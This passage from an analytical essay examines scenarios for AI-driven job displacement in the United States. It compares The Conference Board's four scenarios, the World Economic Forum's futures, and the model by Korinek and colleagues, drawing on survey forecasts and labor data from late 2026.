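In Randall's summary of the massive displacement scenario, AI eliminates jobs on the scale of the worst economic shocks in US history. Randall does not say which shocks The Conference Board means, how fast the losses would come or how long they would last. The obvious comparisons are the Great Depression, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

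| Episode | Highest monthly unemployment | Highest annual unemployment | Equivalent in today's labor force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | No official monthly figure | 24.9% (1933) | 42 million people |
| Financial crisis | 10.0% (October 2009) | 9.6% (2010) | 17 million |
| Pandemic | 14.8% (April 2020) | 8.1% (2020) | 25 million |
| November 2026 | 4.0% | | 6.9 million |

The last column uses the monthly peak where one exists. The 1933 figure is a later estimate because the government did not yet run a monthly survey. It counts people on public work programs as unemployed.

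Ten percent unemployment is a reasonable minimum for this scenario, since the rate reached at least that level in all three episodes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

### How it would differ from a recession

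In a recession, people spend less, so businesses need fewer workers for a while. A restaurant that lays off its cooks still needs cooks when the customers return. In April 2020, about 18 million of the 23 million unemployed said they were on temporary layoff, and by October the unemployment rate was below 7 percent. Recovery took years after the financial crisis, but when employers eventually hired again, they still needed people for most of the work.

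If AI has taken over a paralegal's tasks, the job does not come back when the economy improves. The usual remedies, lower interest rates and government spending, would also help less. They create jobs by raising demand, but a firm that can meet new demand with software has little reason to hire.

But the country would probably be getting richer. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent while the economy produces about a third more than it would without AI. The government could then afford to support displaced workers more easily than it could in a depression, if it could agree on whom to tax.

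A technological shock could also cause an ordinary recession. Displaced workers spend less, so shops and restaurants lay off people whose jobs AI can't do. Korinek and colleagues leave this effect out of their model, which could therefore understate unemployment.

### How many people would have to lose their jobs

Raising the unemployment rate from 4 to 10 percent would put about 10 million more people out of work. How many displacements this would take depends on how long people search for new jobs. The formula is the same one that shows how uneven disruption can stay hidden, and the table assumes a labor force of 170 million.

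| Unemployment rises from 4% to | Additional unemployed | Displacements per year, six-month searches | Displacements per year, two-year searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | 20 million | 5 million |
| 14.8% | 18 million | 37 million | 9 million |
| 25% | 36 million | 71 million | 18 million |

US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people in an ordinary year, and most of them find work within months. AI would have to double that number to bring unemployment to 10 percent if the workers it displaced took six months to find new jobs, but would only have to increase it by a quarter if they took two years. Longer job searches could therefore do as much harm as more layoffs.

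According to Korinek and colleagues, a normal job search takes about three months. They asked almost 11,000 US adults how long someone displaced by AI in 2030 would need to find a job in a new occupation, and the median answer was about eight months. Searches may already be getting longer. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that research by the investment bank Goldman Sachs found that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, with those aged 35 and older hit hardest. Adding five weeks to a six-month search raises the number of unemployed people by about a fifth, even if layoffs stay the same.

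Job searches would probably lengthen much more if most office work shrank at once. Korinek and colleagues found that only 28 percent of unemployed sales and office workers who find a job move into manual, service or other work outside the cognitive occupations, compared with 10 percent of unemployed managers and professionals who find one. A displaced paralegal normally looks for another office job, and in this scenario there would be far fewer of those.

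### Four premises and the objections to them

The argument for massive displacement has four premises:

- AI comes to do most cognitive tasks.
- AI costs less than people do.
- Employers adopt it faster than workers can move to other jobs.
- New kinds of work also go to AI.

**AI comes to do most cognitive tasks.** By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are also taking over ordinary office work. *AI-Driven Replacement Of Workers Will Be 'Fairly Significant'* (Alspach, 2026) describes a technology services company where two employees used to spend about four days a month reconciling bills. With AI, one person now does it in 30 to 45 minutes.

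The main objection is that human bottlenecks remain, as they have in software. When AI makes other tasks cheaper, businesses spend relatively more on the bottlenecks, and so on the people who handle them. Korinek and colleagues build this into their model by assuming an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, so when one task becomes 10 percent cheaper, businesses use only about 5 percent more of it. Under that assumption, the share of spending that goes to people is

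human share = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × √*c*),

where *h* is the fraction of the work that people still do, measured by what it cost before AI, and *c* is the cost of AI relative to a person doing the same task.

If AI does half the work at a tenth of the cost, people still receive 76 percent of the spending, but if it does 90 percent at that cost, they receive 26 percent. The bottlenecks therefore protect workers well at first, but much less once few human tasks remain. They can also disappear, as code review partly did at the company He and colleagues studied.

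**AI costs less than people do.** That company's monthly bill for one AI tool reached $856 per developer, far less than a developer's salary. But people may still want a human nurse or teacher even if a machine is cheaper. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume very rapid AI progress, the economists still expected care and service jobs to grow from about 46 percent of the labor force in 2025 to 57 percent in 2050.

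This preference protects some occupations much better than others. Few patients care who processes a hospital's bills. A hospital that saves money on billing can spend it on nurses, but that helps billing clerks only if they can become nurses.

Workers could also keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. Korinek and colleagues point out that when demand for cognitive work falls, more jobs disappear if wages adjust slowly. Cheap AI could therefore lead to poorly paid work instead of unemployment. But if AI does a $30-an-hour clerk's work for $3 an hour, the clerk can't match that price without earning less than the legal minimum wage.

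**Employers adopt AI faster than workers can move.** Economists doubt this premise more than any other part of the argument. Slow and uneven adoption was the reason they most often gave Karger and colleagues for expecting only modest economic growth from powerful AI. They pointed to the long delays in adopting electricity and computers, and some added that shortages of energy, chips and data centers could slow AI down.

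Current use supports them. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and they assume that people used it about one time in ten for those tasks, or for 1.4 percent of all work. But adoption by firms is rising and has reached 25 percent according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Goldman Sachs report.

One good reply is that a new company organized around AI from the start has no old procedures to change and can take customers from slower rivals. Another is that employers can shrink their staff without laying anyone off. Alspach reports that Raphael Bostic, a former president of the Atlanta Fed, told a conference in October that many employers had become reluctant to replace workers who leave. Bostic had not seen AI replace whole departments, but expected "a fairly significant amount" of replacement eventually.

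Even without layoffs, employment can fall quickly if employers stop replacing workers who leave. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in normal times, about 0.63 percent of workers in cognitive occupations leave their jobs each month and start looking for another. If employers filled none of those jobs, cognitive employment would fall by about 7 percent in a year and by almost a third in five years. These occupations employ more than half of US workers, so the first year's loss would be at least six million jobs. A complete hiring freeze is unrealistic, and people would quit less often if they saw no openings, but a partial freeze could still eliminate millions of jobs.

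**New kinds of work also go to AI.** In the past, technology created new tasks for people as it automated old ones. Korinek and colleagues cite the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that the United States gained new tasks about as fast as it automated old ones from 1947 to 1987, but about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. Ramírez and colleagues expect the economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces.

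This record is reassuring, but it comes from machines that could do only a few things. The word processor replaced typists but couldn't do the new work of maintaining office computers. An AI system that can do most existing cognitive tasks could probably learn many of the new ones too. New work for people would then have to come mostly from physical jobs, until robots improve, or from jobs where customers want a person. Bostic thinks businesses have shown a "lack of imagination" about what the new jobs might be, though it's also possible that there are none to imagine.

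All four premises have to hold for unemployment to reach 10 percent and stay there. Rapid adoption seems the least likely of them over the next few years. Over a few decades, slow adoption offers less protection, and the outcome depends more on whether people get the new work.

### What economists and AI experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, put these questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with outstanding records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. The AI experts came from AI companies and policy organizations. Karger and colleagues ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents spent an average of eight hours on it.

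Economists estimated the chances of three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate case, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid case, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including everything that paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents do. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow case a 39 percent chance, the moderate case 47 percent and the rapid case 14 percent.

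Respondents then forecast the labor force participation rate, which was 62.6 percent in January 2025. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
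| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Much of the decline is due to an aging population rather than AI. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2050 forecast for rapid progress, 55.0 percent, with the one for slow progress, 59.2 percent. The difference of 4.2 percentage points, applied to about 270 million adults, is 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million. This is the source of the headline that AI could push 10 million Americans out of the workforce. Spread over more than 20 years, that would be less than half a million people a year.

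Even when economists assume that AI can outdo people at most tasks by 2030, their median forecast for unemployment is about 6 percent, which is well short of massive displacement. Their overall median forecast is about 5 percent.

The economists are much less certain than the medians suggest. Karger and colleagues combined their individual ranges into a single distribution, which gives about a one in seven chance that labor force participation falls below 45 percent by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. At 45 percent, the labor force would have about 38 million fewer people than in the slow-progress case, a loss comparable in size to Depression-era unemployment. Multiplying that chance by the 14 percent probability of rapid progress gives an overall chance of about 2 percent. This rough figure covers only one route to massive displacement, because AI that progresses moderately until 2030 could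 still transform work by 2050.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The premise about AI's abilities is therefore the smaller source of disagreement, so a new model that passes harder tests will not settle the debate about jobs.

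The survey has two weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers partly corrects for this. The forecasts are also at least ten months old. AI agents may already be close to meeting the slow case's 2030 standard for software, so respondents might now give rapid progress a higher probability. But the slow case also includes robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes.

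### The labor market in late 2026

Nothing in the current data looks like massive displacement. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and employment fell by 6,000 jobs from October (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Job growth averaged about 47,000 a month from September through November, after the government lowered its September and October estimates by a total of 78,000.

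The weakness was mostly outside the jobs most exposed to AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, and transportation and warehousing lost 13,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI equipment.

Unemployment fell partly because people left the labor force, which shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. Some may have given up looking for work, while others retired or left the country. If all one million had stayed and been counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6 percent, still less than half the 2009 peak.

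The participation rate was 61.8 percent, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). It has already fallen half the 1.6 points that the median economist expected between January 2025 and 2030. If it keeps falling at this pace, it will be lower in 2030 than economists forecast, though the figure alone can't show whether AI is responsible.

Goldman Sachs has tried to count AI's effects on jobs directly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares 208,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI with 319,000 additional construction jobs from building data centers. The layoffs date from May 2023 to October 2026, an average of about 60,000 a year. Massive displacement would require at least five million layoffs a year, even if laid-off workers took two years to find new jobs.

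The jobs building data centers don't make up for the layoffs, because a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician, and many of those jobs will end when construction is finished.

### Why the layoff count could be wrong

The figure of 208,000 depends on what employers say, and they have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Another may lay off staff to pay for AI equipment, in which case AI caused the layoffs without automating the work. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, doubts that automation explains these layoffs and cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak in which AI users worked 90 minutes longer each day than nonusers. That comparison is weak evidence, since people with too much to do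 may be the most likely to try AI.

Employers can also understate AI's role. CFi.CN notes that Goldman counts only publicly announced layoffs for which the company cited AI as a reason. A manager who fears bad press can call layoffs caused by AI a restructuring. A translation agency whose clients have switched to AI will probably blame its layoffs on falling orders. The count also leaves out jobs that employers don't refill when someone quits, and freelancers who lose clients.

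Recent changes in the count are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Employers blamed AI for about 1,200 layoffs in October, according to Wilkins, compared with an average of about 5,000 a month since May 2023. They now cite market and economic conditions more often. This could mean that AI is replacing fewer people or that employers have become less inclined to blame it. In a Conference Board survey of more than 250 human resources leaders, 6 percent of organizations named AI as a primary reason for layoffs, according to TechIntelPro.

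The conclusion would hold even if the true number were ten times as high. AI would then have displaced about 600,000 people a year, roughly an eighth of what the massive displacement scenario requires.

### Layoffs that wait for a recession

Layoffs may not stay low, because employers tend to put them off. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A manager who no longer needs three of ten clerks may keep them while business is good, to avoid an unpleasant decision, and let them go when sales fall and everyone else is cutting staff too. Goldman expects the present pattern of little hiring and little firing to last one more year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Skeptics quoted in the same article argue that bosses keep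 people for reasons largely unrelated to output, which would make the layoffs smaller or later even if AI could do the work.

The effect on unemployment depends heavily on how quickly workers lose their jobs and how long they take to find new ones. One in 11 workers is about 15 million people. If employers displaced them evenly over ten years and each found work in six months, unemployment would be about 0.4 percentage points higher. If employers displaced them all during a two-year recession and each needed a year to find work, it would be 4.4 points higher, which would bring today's rate above 8 percent. The recession would also put other people out of work, and another two points would push unemployment past its 2009 peak.

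## How the four scenarios differ, and how they compare with other sets

The Conference Board's scenarios can follow one another. For example, if a recession brought years of postponed layoffs at once, uneven disruption could become massive displacement within months. Some scenarios can also happen at the same time, because they concern different questions.

### Which scenarios can happen together

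The definitions in Randall's article touch on how many jobs disappear, where, how fast, and who gains. None of the scenarios covers all four.

| Scenario | How many jobs disappear | Where | How fast | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual augmentation | Few | Not stated | Slowly | Workers in general |
| Concentrated gains | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A few industries and roles |
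| Uneven disruption | A significant number | Certain occupations | Not stated | Not stated |
| Massive displacement | As many as in the worst US downturns | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Gradual augmentation, uneven disruption and massive displacement differ mainly in how many jobs disappear, so only one of them can describe the whole country at a given time. But the borders between them are vague. If unemployment rose to 7 percent because clerks and programmers couldn't find work while hospitals were short of staff, people could reasonably disagree about whether this was uneven disruption or massive displacement.

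Concentrated gains can coincide with gradual augmentation or massive displacement, as well as with uneven disruption. Suppose a few banks and software companies collect most of the benefit from AI. If their employees keep their jobs and workers elsewhere get a little help from AI, the outcome also fits gradual augmentation. If AI replaces office workers throughout the economy and the same few companies own the software, the outcome also fits massive displacement.

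A forecaster could give concentrated gains a 60 percent chance and uneven disruption a 50 percent chance without contradiction, because both can come true. To get probabilities that add up to 100 percent, the forecaster would need six scenarios, each pairing one of the three levels of job loss with either concentrated or widely shared gains. In one of the six, which is easy to miss in the original four, many people lose their jobs but most of the gain reaches the public through lower prices.

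### Two cases that are hard to classify

Broadly, US unemployment is stable in late 2026, but employers are hiring fewer beginners. Stable unemployment rules out massive displacement for now. Choosing between the milder scenarios requires data on total employment in the affected occupations.

In a hypothetical occupation with 10,000 workers under 26 and 90,000 older ones, a 19 percent fall in young workers leaves 8,100. If the number of older workers rises by 2.1 percent, the occupation still employs about 100,000 people, which fits gradual augmentation. If the number of older workers stays the same, the occupation shrinks by only 1.9 percent, too little to count as a "significant job loss". But the people employers don't hire this year would have been the experienced workers of 2035. If hiring stays too low to replace those who retire, the occupation shrinks every year without any layoffs.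 The case therefore best fits an early form of uneven disruption if low hiring lasts, and gradual augmentation if hiring recovers.

In the other hard case, employment rises while the labor share falls. The labor share is easy to misread because workers' total income also depends on the size of the economy:

labor income = labor share × GDP.

Suppose GDP rises from 100 to 108 while the labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent. Labor income rises from 60 to 61.6, or 2.6 percent, and if employment has grown by 1 percent, the average worker earns 1.6 percent more. Owners' income rises from 40 to 46.4, or 16 percent. Workers have more jobs and better pay, as in gradual augmentation, but owners receive four-fifths of the gain, so the outcome also fits concentrated gains if owners count as a group. Randall defines that scenario by industries and roles, so it also matters whether the profits are in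 a few industries or spread across most of them.

A falling labor share doesn't necessarily mean falling labor income, as the economist Tabarrok argues in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026). Tabarrok's example is the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, in which the labor share falls by a quarter but labor income stays the same because GDP rises by a third. With slower growth, labor income could fall by about 3 percent, as it would if the labor share fell to 57 percent and GDP rose by only 2 percent.

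### The World Economic Forum's four futures

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, published in January 2026, covers the world rather than the United States alone. The Forum drew on workshops with corporate strategy chiefs and other experts. Its futures for 2030 differ in whether AI progress is exponential or incremental and whether workforce readiness is widespread or limited. Readiness means that enough workers have the skills an AI-driven economy needs.

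| Future | AI progress | Workforce readiness | Closest Conference Board scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Widespread | None |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | Limited | Massive displacement |
| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental | Widespread | Gradual augmentation |
| Stalled Progress | Incremental | Limited | Uneven disruption with concentrated gains |

In the Co-Pilot Economy, an "AI bubble" in the stock market has burst, and companies have settled for using AI to help with particular tasks. More than 40 percent of the skills that jobs require have changed by 2030, but workers have had the training to keep up. This is close to The Conference Board's gradual augmentation scenario, which, as Randall describes it, does not depend on a market crash.

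In the Age of Displacement, automating a job costs much less than retraining the person who does it. Technology performs more than half of all tasks, and almost 90 percent in the most exposed sectors. Displaced workers turn to gig work, care work and other jobs that rely on human contact, but these can't absorb them all. The scenario closely matches massive displacement, and it also includes concentrated gains, because a handful of companies control the leading models and the computers that run them.

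Stalled Progress combines two of The Conference Board's scenarios. Routine and entry-level jobs are hit hardest, while skilled trades become more valuable, as in uneven disruption. The few companies and regions with AI expertise get most of the gains. Many displaced workers find new jobs that are less productive and less secure, so the unemployment rate alone would understate the damage.

Supercharged Progress has no counterpart. It resembles uneven disruption in that many occupations vanish and new ones grow quickly, but global economic growth is close to double digits and some workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees". Despite the scenario's name, wages plummet in most sectors, and even people in care and hospitality gradually earn less as others compete for their jobs.

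The Forum's set has no separate counterpart to Concentrated gains, because inequality widens in all four of its scenarios. Executives seem to expect something similar. In a 2024 survey of more than 10,000 executives that the Forum cites, 45 percent expected AI to increase profit margins and 12 percent expected it to raise wages.

The Conference Board sorts its scenarios by outcome, while the Forum sorts its scenarios by cause. Employers and governments can influence one of those causes, workforce readiness, by training people. This makes the Forum's set more useful for planning if the causes lead to the outcomes it describes, which is doubtful for workforce readiness. In the Age of Displacement, employers who can't find skilled workers automate faster. But companies also need skilled people to install and supervise AI, so a shortage could slow automation, and in Stalled Progress it does hold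 AI back. The Forum's axes also leave out customer demand, which can determine whether an occupation grows or shrinks as it becomes more productive.

### How the Anthropic Institute's model works

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the model by Korinek and colleagues in September 2026. The model covers the United States up to 2030. Its three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme change) use the same equations with different assumptions.

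Korinek and colleagues divide workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62 percent, and everyone else. In their calculation, AI affects only cognitive work. In 2030 it can help with 30 percent of all work, and people use it for 40 percent of that work, so AI plays a part in 12 percent of all work.

The next step is productivity. Each use of AI makes the work 57 percent more productive, or 0.45 on the logarithmic scale in the equations. Labor receives 60 percent of national income, so the output from a given amount of labor and capital rises by about

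0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3 percent.

GDP rises more, by 8.3 percent, because automation makes investment more profitable. Businesses end up with 14 percent more computers, buildings and other capital than they would have without AI.

Productivity gains lead to displacement when AI does the work alone. In the substantial scenario, three-quarters of AI use is automation, and for every four tasks that AI takes over, people get one new task. The share of work that moves from people to AI is therefore 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 7 percent. Employers of cognitive workers then need fewer people at the current wage. Pay in these occupations falls only slowly toward the level at which everyone would keep a job, so employers stop replacing people who quit and, if that is not enough, lay others off.

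In the last step, displaced workers look for jobs in both groups of occupations, but a search outside their own group is 8 percent as effective as one inside it, compared with 17 percent in normal times. The growing occupations also need time to create jobs. Unemployment rises by the number of people cognitive employers have let go minus the number other employers have hired.

These are the main assumptions for 2030 in each scenario:

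| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain from each use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
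| Effectiveness of searching outside one's group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

And these are the results:

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
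| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts annual GDP at $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI.

The modest scenario resembles gradual augmentation, and the extreme one resembles massive displacement, with nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed. The substantial scenario is a mild form of uneven disruption. Cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent, or about four million jobs, while employment in other occupations rises by 4.6 percent. The cognitive losses amount to a little over a million jobs a year. Ramírez and colleagues expect about the same pace of occupation changes from all kinds of automation, with 11 million over a decade. The labor share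 falls in all three scenarios, so each includes some concentration of gains among owners.

### What the results depend on

Korinek and colleagues tested how much their results depend on how fast wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, they assume that half the gap between actual cognitive wages and the level that would keep everyone employed closes each year. If the whole gap closed at once, overall unemployment would be 3.1 percent, lower than today, but cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than they would without AI. If wages took seven years to close half the gap, unemployment would be 15.2 percent and cognitive wages would be slightly higher than without AI.

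The same AI could therefore produce either mass unemployment or a collapse in pay. The Conference Board's massive displacement scenario covers only mass unemployment, because it measures lost jobs. It would not include an accountant who keeps a job at 58 percent of the expected salary.

The results also depend on how quickly businesses can add capital. If they can build data centers and other equipment easily, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 30 percent higher than without AI. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and the average wage is 9 percent lower.

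Workers can lose income even when AI is less capable. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's AI with scarce capital and the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and job searches. GDP rose by 7.2 percent, but workers' total income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Tabarrok's point that labor income can hold up would not apply here, because AI takes over a lot of work without making it much cheaper.

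The model assumes an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. At that value, cheaper cognitive work never attracts enough extra demand to keep everyone in cognitive occupations busy, so employment in them shrinks in every scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, reports that some economists who reviewed a draft questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. Running the model can't settle that question, because the decline follows from the assumed elasticity.

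The division into two groups is also crude. Anthropic's guide gives nursing as an example of a job that displaced programmers might move into, but the model classes nurses as cognitive workers, so in the extreme scenario their pay falls along with the programmers'. In the model, workers who switch groups immediately earn the same as everyone else in their new group, although studies of displaced workers have found large and lasting earnings losses. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which could threaten the jobs that are supposed to absorb displaced office workers.

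The modest scenario may already be out of date. In it, AI is involved in 4 percent of work by 2030 and makes that work 30 percent more productive, which raises workers' overall productivity by about 1.2 percent. Workers estimated that AI was already saving 2.2 percent of all work hours in May 2026, though not all of the saved time turns into output. Anthropic's guide says some reviewers also thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible, while others regarded the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment.

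Anthropic sells the technology the model is about, and investors may value an AI company more highly if they believe AI could raise GDP by a third. But 18 percent unemployment among office workers, the people most likely to use Anthropic's products, is bad publicity. The paper states that its views are not necessarily Anthropic's. A more practical concern is that the estimate of how much work AI could help with in 2026 comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's own product. Readers can check for bias because the equations are public and an online tool lets anyone change the main assumptions.

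### What numbers add to a scenario

Numbers make it easier to see what a scenario requires. In the Forum's Supercharged Progress, for example, the economy booms while wages plummet in most sectors. If GDP in an economy like the United States rose by 30 percent, the average wage fell by 10 percent and employment stayed the same, the labor share would fall from 60 percent to 0.60 × 0.90 / 1.30, or about 42 percent. That is lower than in the extreme scenario. It is possible, and Korinek and colleagues get a similar labor share when capital is scarce, but nothing in the Forum's description indicates that so much income would have to move from workers to owners.

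Verbal scenarios can include effects that are hard to put into equations. In the Age of Displacement, consumers lose confidence, governments collect less tax, and failures in AI systems disrupt whole economies. The model by Korinek and colleagues leaves out recessions, financial crises and politics, so its extreme scenario shows a rich country with high unemployment and no panic. A company that plans only with the model's figures would probably prepare too little for falling sales.

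Neither approach includes an estimate of how likely each future is. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not say which of its scenarios is more likely, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. When they ran the answers from their survey of US adults through the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 percent. This result reflects what the public expects, but it is weak evidence of what will happen. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

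Numbers are most useful for finding out which assumptions matter. The 11.9 percent unemployment rate is unreliable, because a different assumption about wages can put it anywhere from 3 to 15 percent. But that range is a good reason for employers and officials to watch pay as closely as layoffs. The Conference Board's scenarios would be more useful if they included a few numbers like these.

### Indicators that would tell the four apart

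The table suggests what to look for. The unemployment thresholds are approximate and assume no ordinary recession at the same time.

| Indicator | Gradual augmentation | Concentrated gains | Uneven disruption | Massive displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | About 4% | No clear signal | Up by less than about one point | 10% or more |
| Employment in exposed occupations | Keeps pace with the rest | No clear signal | Falls while others grow | Falls faster than others can hire |
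| Time to find a new job | About three months | No clear signal | Longer for people from exposed occupations | Longer for almost everyone |
| Pay in exposed occupations | Rises | Rises in a few roles | Falls behind | Falls, or holds up only for those still employed |
| Productivity and profits | Grow in most industries | Grow in a few industries | No clear signal | No clear signal |

The concentrated gains scenario has little effect on the employment measures because it can accompany any level of job loss. It is detectable only from the spread of profits, productivity and pay. The table omits the labor share because it falls in all three of the model's scenarios, so only the size of the fall would help tell them apart.

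Most of these indicators will be slow to show which scenario is occurring, because the model's scenarios all start from the same point in mid-2026 and almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027.

The growth of AI use could give an earlier warning. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI's share of all work was 1.4 percent in mid-2026. To reach the 2030 figures, that share would have to grow by about 35 percent a year in the modest scenario, 85 percent in the substantial one and 140 percent in the extreme one. Estimates of the current share from other surveys are higher, so it makes sense to follow a single measure over time.

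Rapid growth in AI use would not show whether AI was helping workers or replacing them, because that also depends on how much of the use is automation. In the 2025 data that Korinek and colleagues cite, people handed over the whole task in about half of conversations with Claude's chatbot. When companies built Claude into their own software, the figure was about three-quarters, which is already the share in the substantial scenario.

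## What the report asks leaders to do, and the alternatives

Leaders have to act before they know which scenario is occurring, because most of the indicators will be slow to show it. Randall reports that The Conference Board wants business leaders, policymakers and educators to start preparing now. Young argues that they can prepare without predicting whether AI will create jobs, eliminate them or change how people do them.

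### The cost of waiting

AI's speed is only part of the case for acting early. It also matters how long the preparation takes:

latest starting date = date of need − time needed to prepare.

Suppose a state expects laid-off office workers to need nursing jobs in 2030. If its colleges need a year to hire teachers and the course takes three years, the state has to decide in 2026. But in the model by Korinek and colleagues, the scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027. If the state waits until 2028 for clearer data, the first new nurses will graduate in 2032. SCSP's task force also concludes that waiting for perfect information is the wrong choice.

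But people who prepare early can prepare for the wrong thing. Students who chose programming a few years ago because it looked safe are now entering an occupation where employment of the youngest workers has fallen sharply. Employers face a similar problem. HCAMag's *Why your AI training plan might already be outdated* describes Conference Board research from July 2026, in which Matt Rosenbaum interviewed executives at 35 companies and surveyed nearly 1,300 workers. Most companies that trained staff in AI were still teaching the basics, such as what a large language model is and how to write a clear prompt. Those skills are useful today but may matter less as agents take over sequences of tasks.

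Waiting makes sense when new information could change the decision and little is lost in the meantime. A company can put off a one-day software course until it knows which software it will use, but delaying nurse training is riskier because nurses take years to train.

Only 11 percent of companies have fully built AI into their workforce planning, according to The Conference Board's *Just 11% of Companies Have Fully Integrated AI Implications into Workforce Planning* (2026). Waiting to prepare for AI can be sensible for each company and still bad for the country, because a company doesn't bear all the harm of being unprepared.

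For example, an employer could spend $5,000 now to retrain a clerk who earns $60,000, or wait and pay $10,000 in severance if AI takes over the job. If there is a 30 percent chance that it will, the expected severance is $3,000, so the employer waits. But if the clerk then earned a quarter less for ten years, they would lose $150,000, an expected loss of $45,000. The two expected losses total $48,000, so the training would be worth its cost if it prevented them in just over one case in ten. The employer has little reason to count the clerk's loss, so the government may have to pay for some of the training or require it.

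### The 2024 recommendations

The Conference Board gave detailed advice on the same problem in its April 2024 brief, *Future-Proofing the Workforce for the AI Era*. It may have changed its mind since, so the brief's strengths and weaknesses are not necessarily those of the September 2026 report. The key recommendations were:

- **Education and training:** Expand apprenticeships, with faster federal approval and advice from employers on the skills they need. Offer more science and computing courses from school to university, and train more people to teach them. Make more use of "stackable" credentials, which are short qualifications that add up to a larger one.
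- **Displaced workers:** Provide federal and state support for people who lose jobs to AI, including training and help finding work.
- **Research:** Spend more federal money on AI research, including research on technology that complements people. Spread federal investment in research and advanced manufacturing across every region.
- **Government:** Set up a center of AI expertise for departments and regulators.
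- **Employers:** Review how the organization divides up its work, find out which skills employees lack, tell them about the plans, and invest in retraining.

The brief presented AI partly as a remedy for one of the worst labor shortages in US history. In a labor shortage, the obvious advice is to train people for jobs that employers can't fill. That advice still makes sense for nursing and electrical work in late 2026, but employers as a whole are adding few jobs. The new report includes the possibility of massive displacement, which suggests that The Conference Board now takes a shortage of jobs seriously too.

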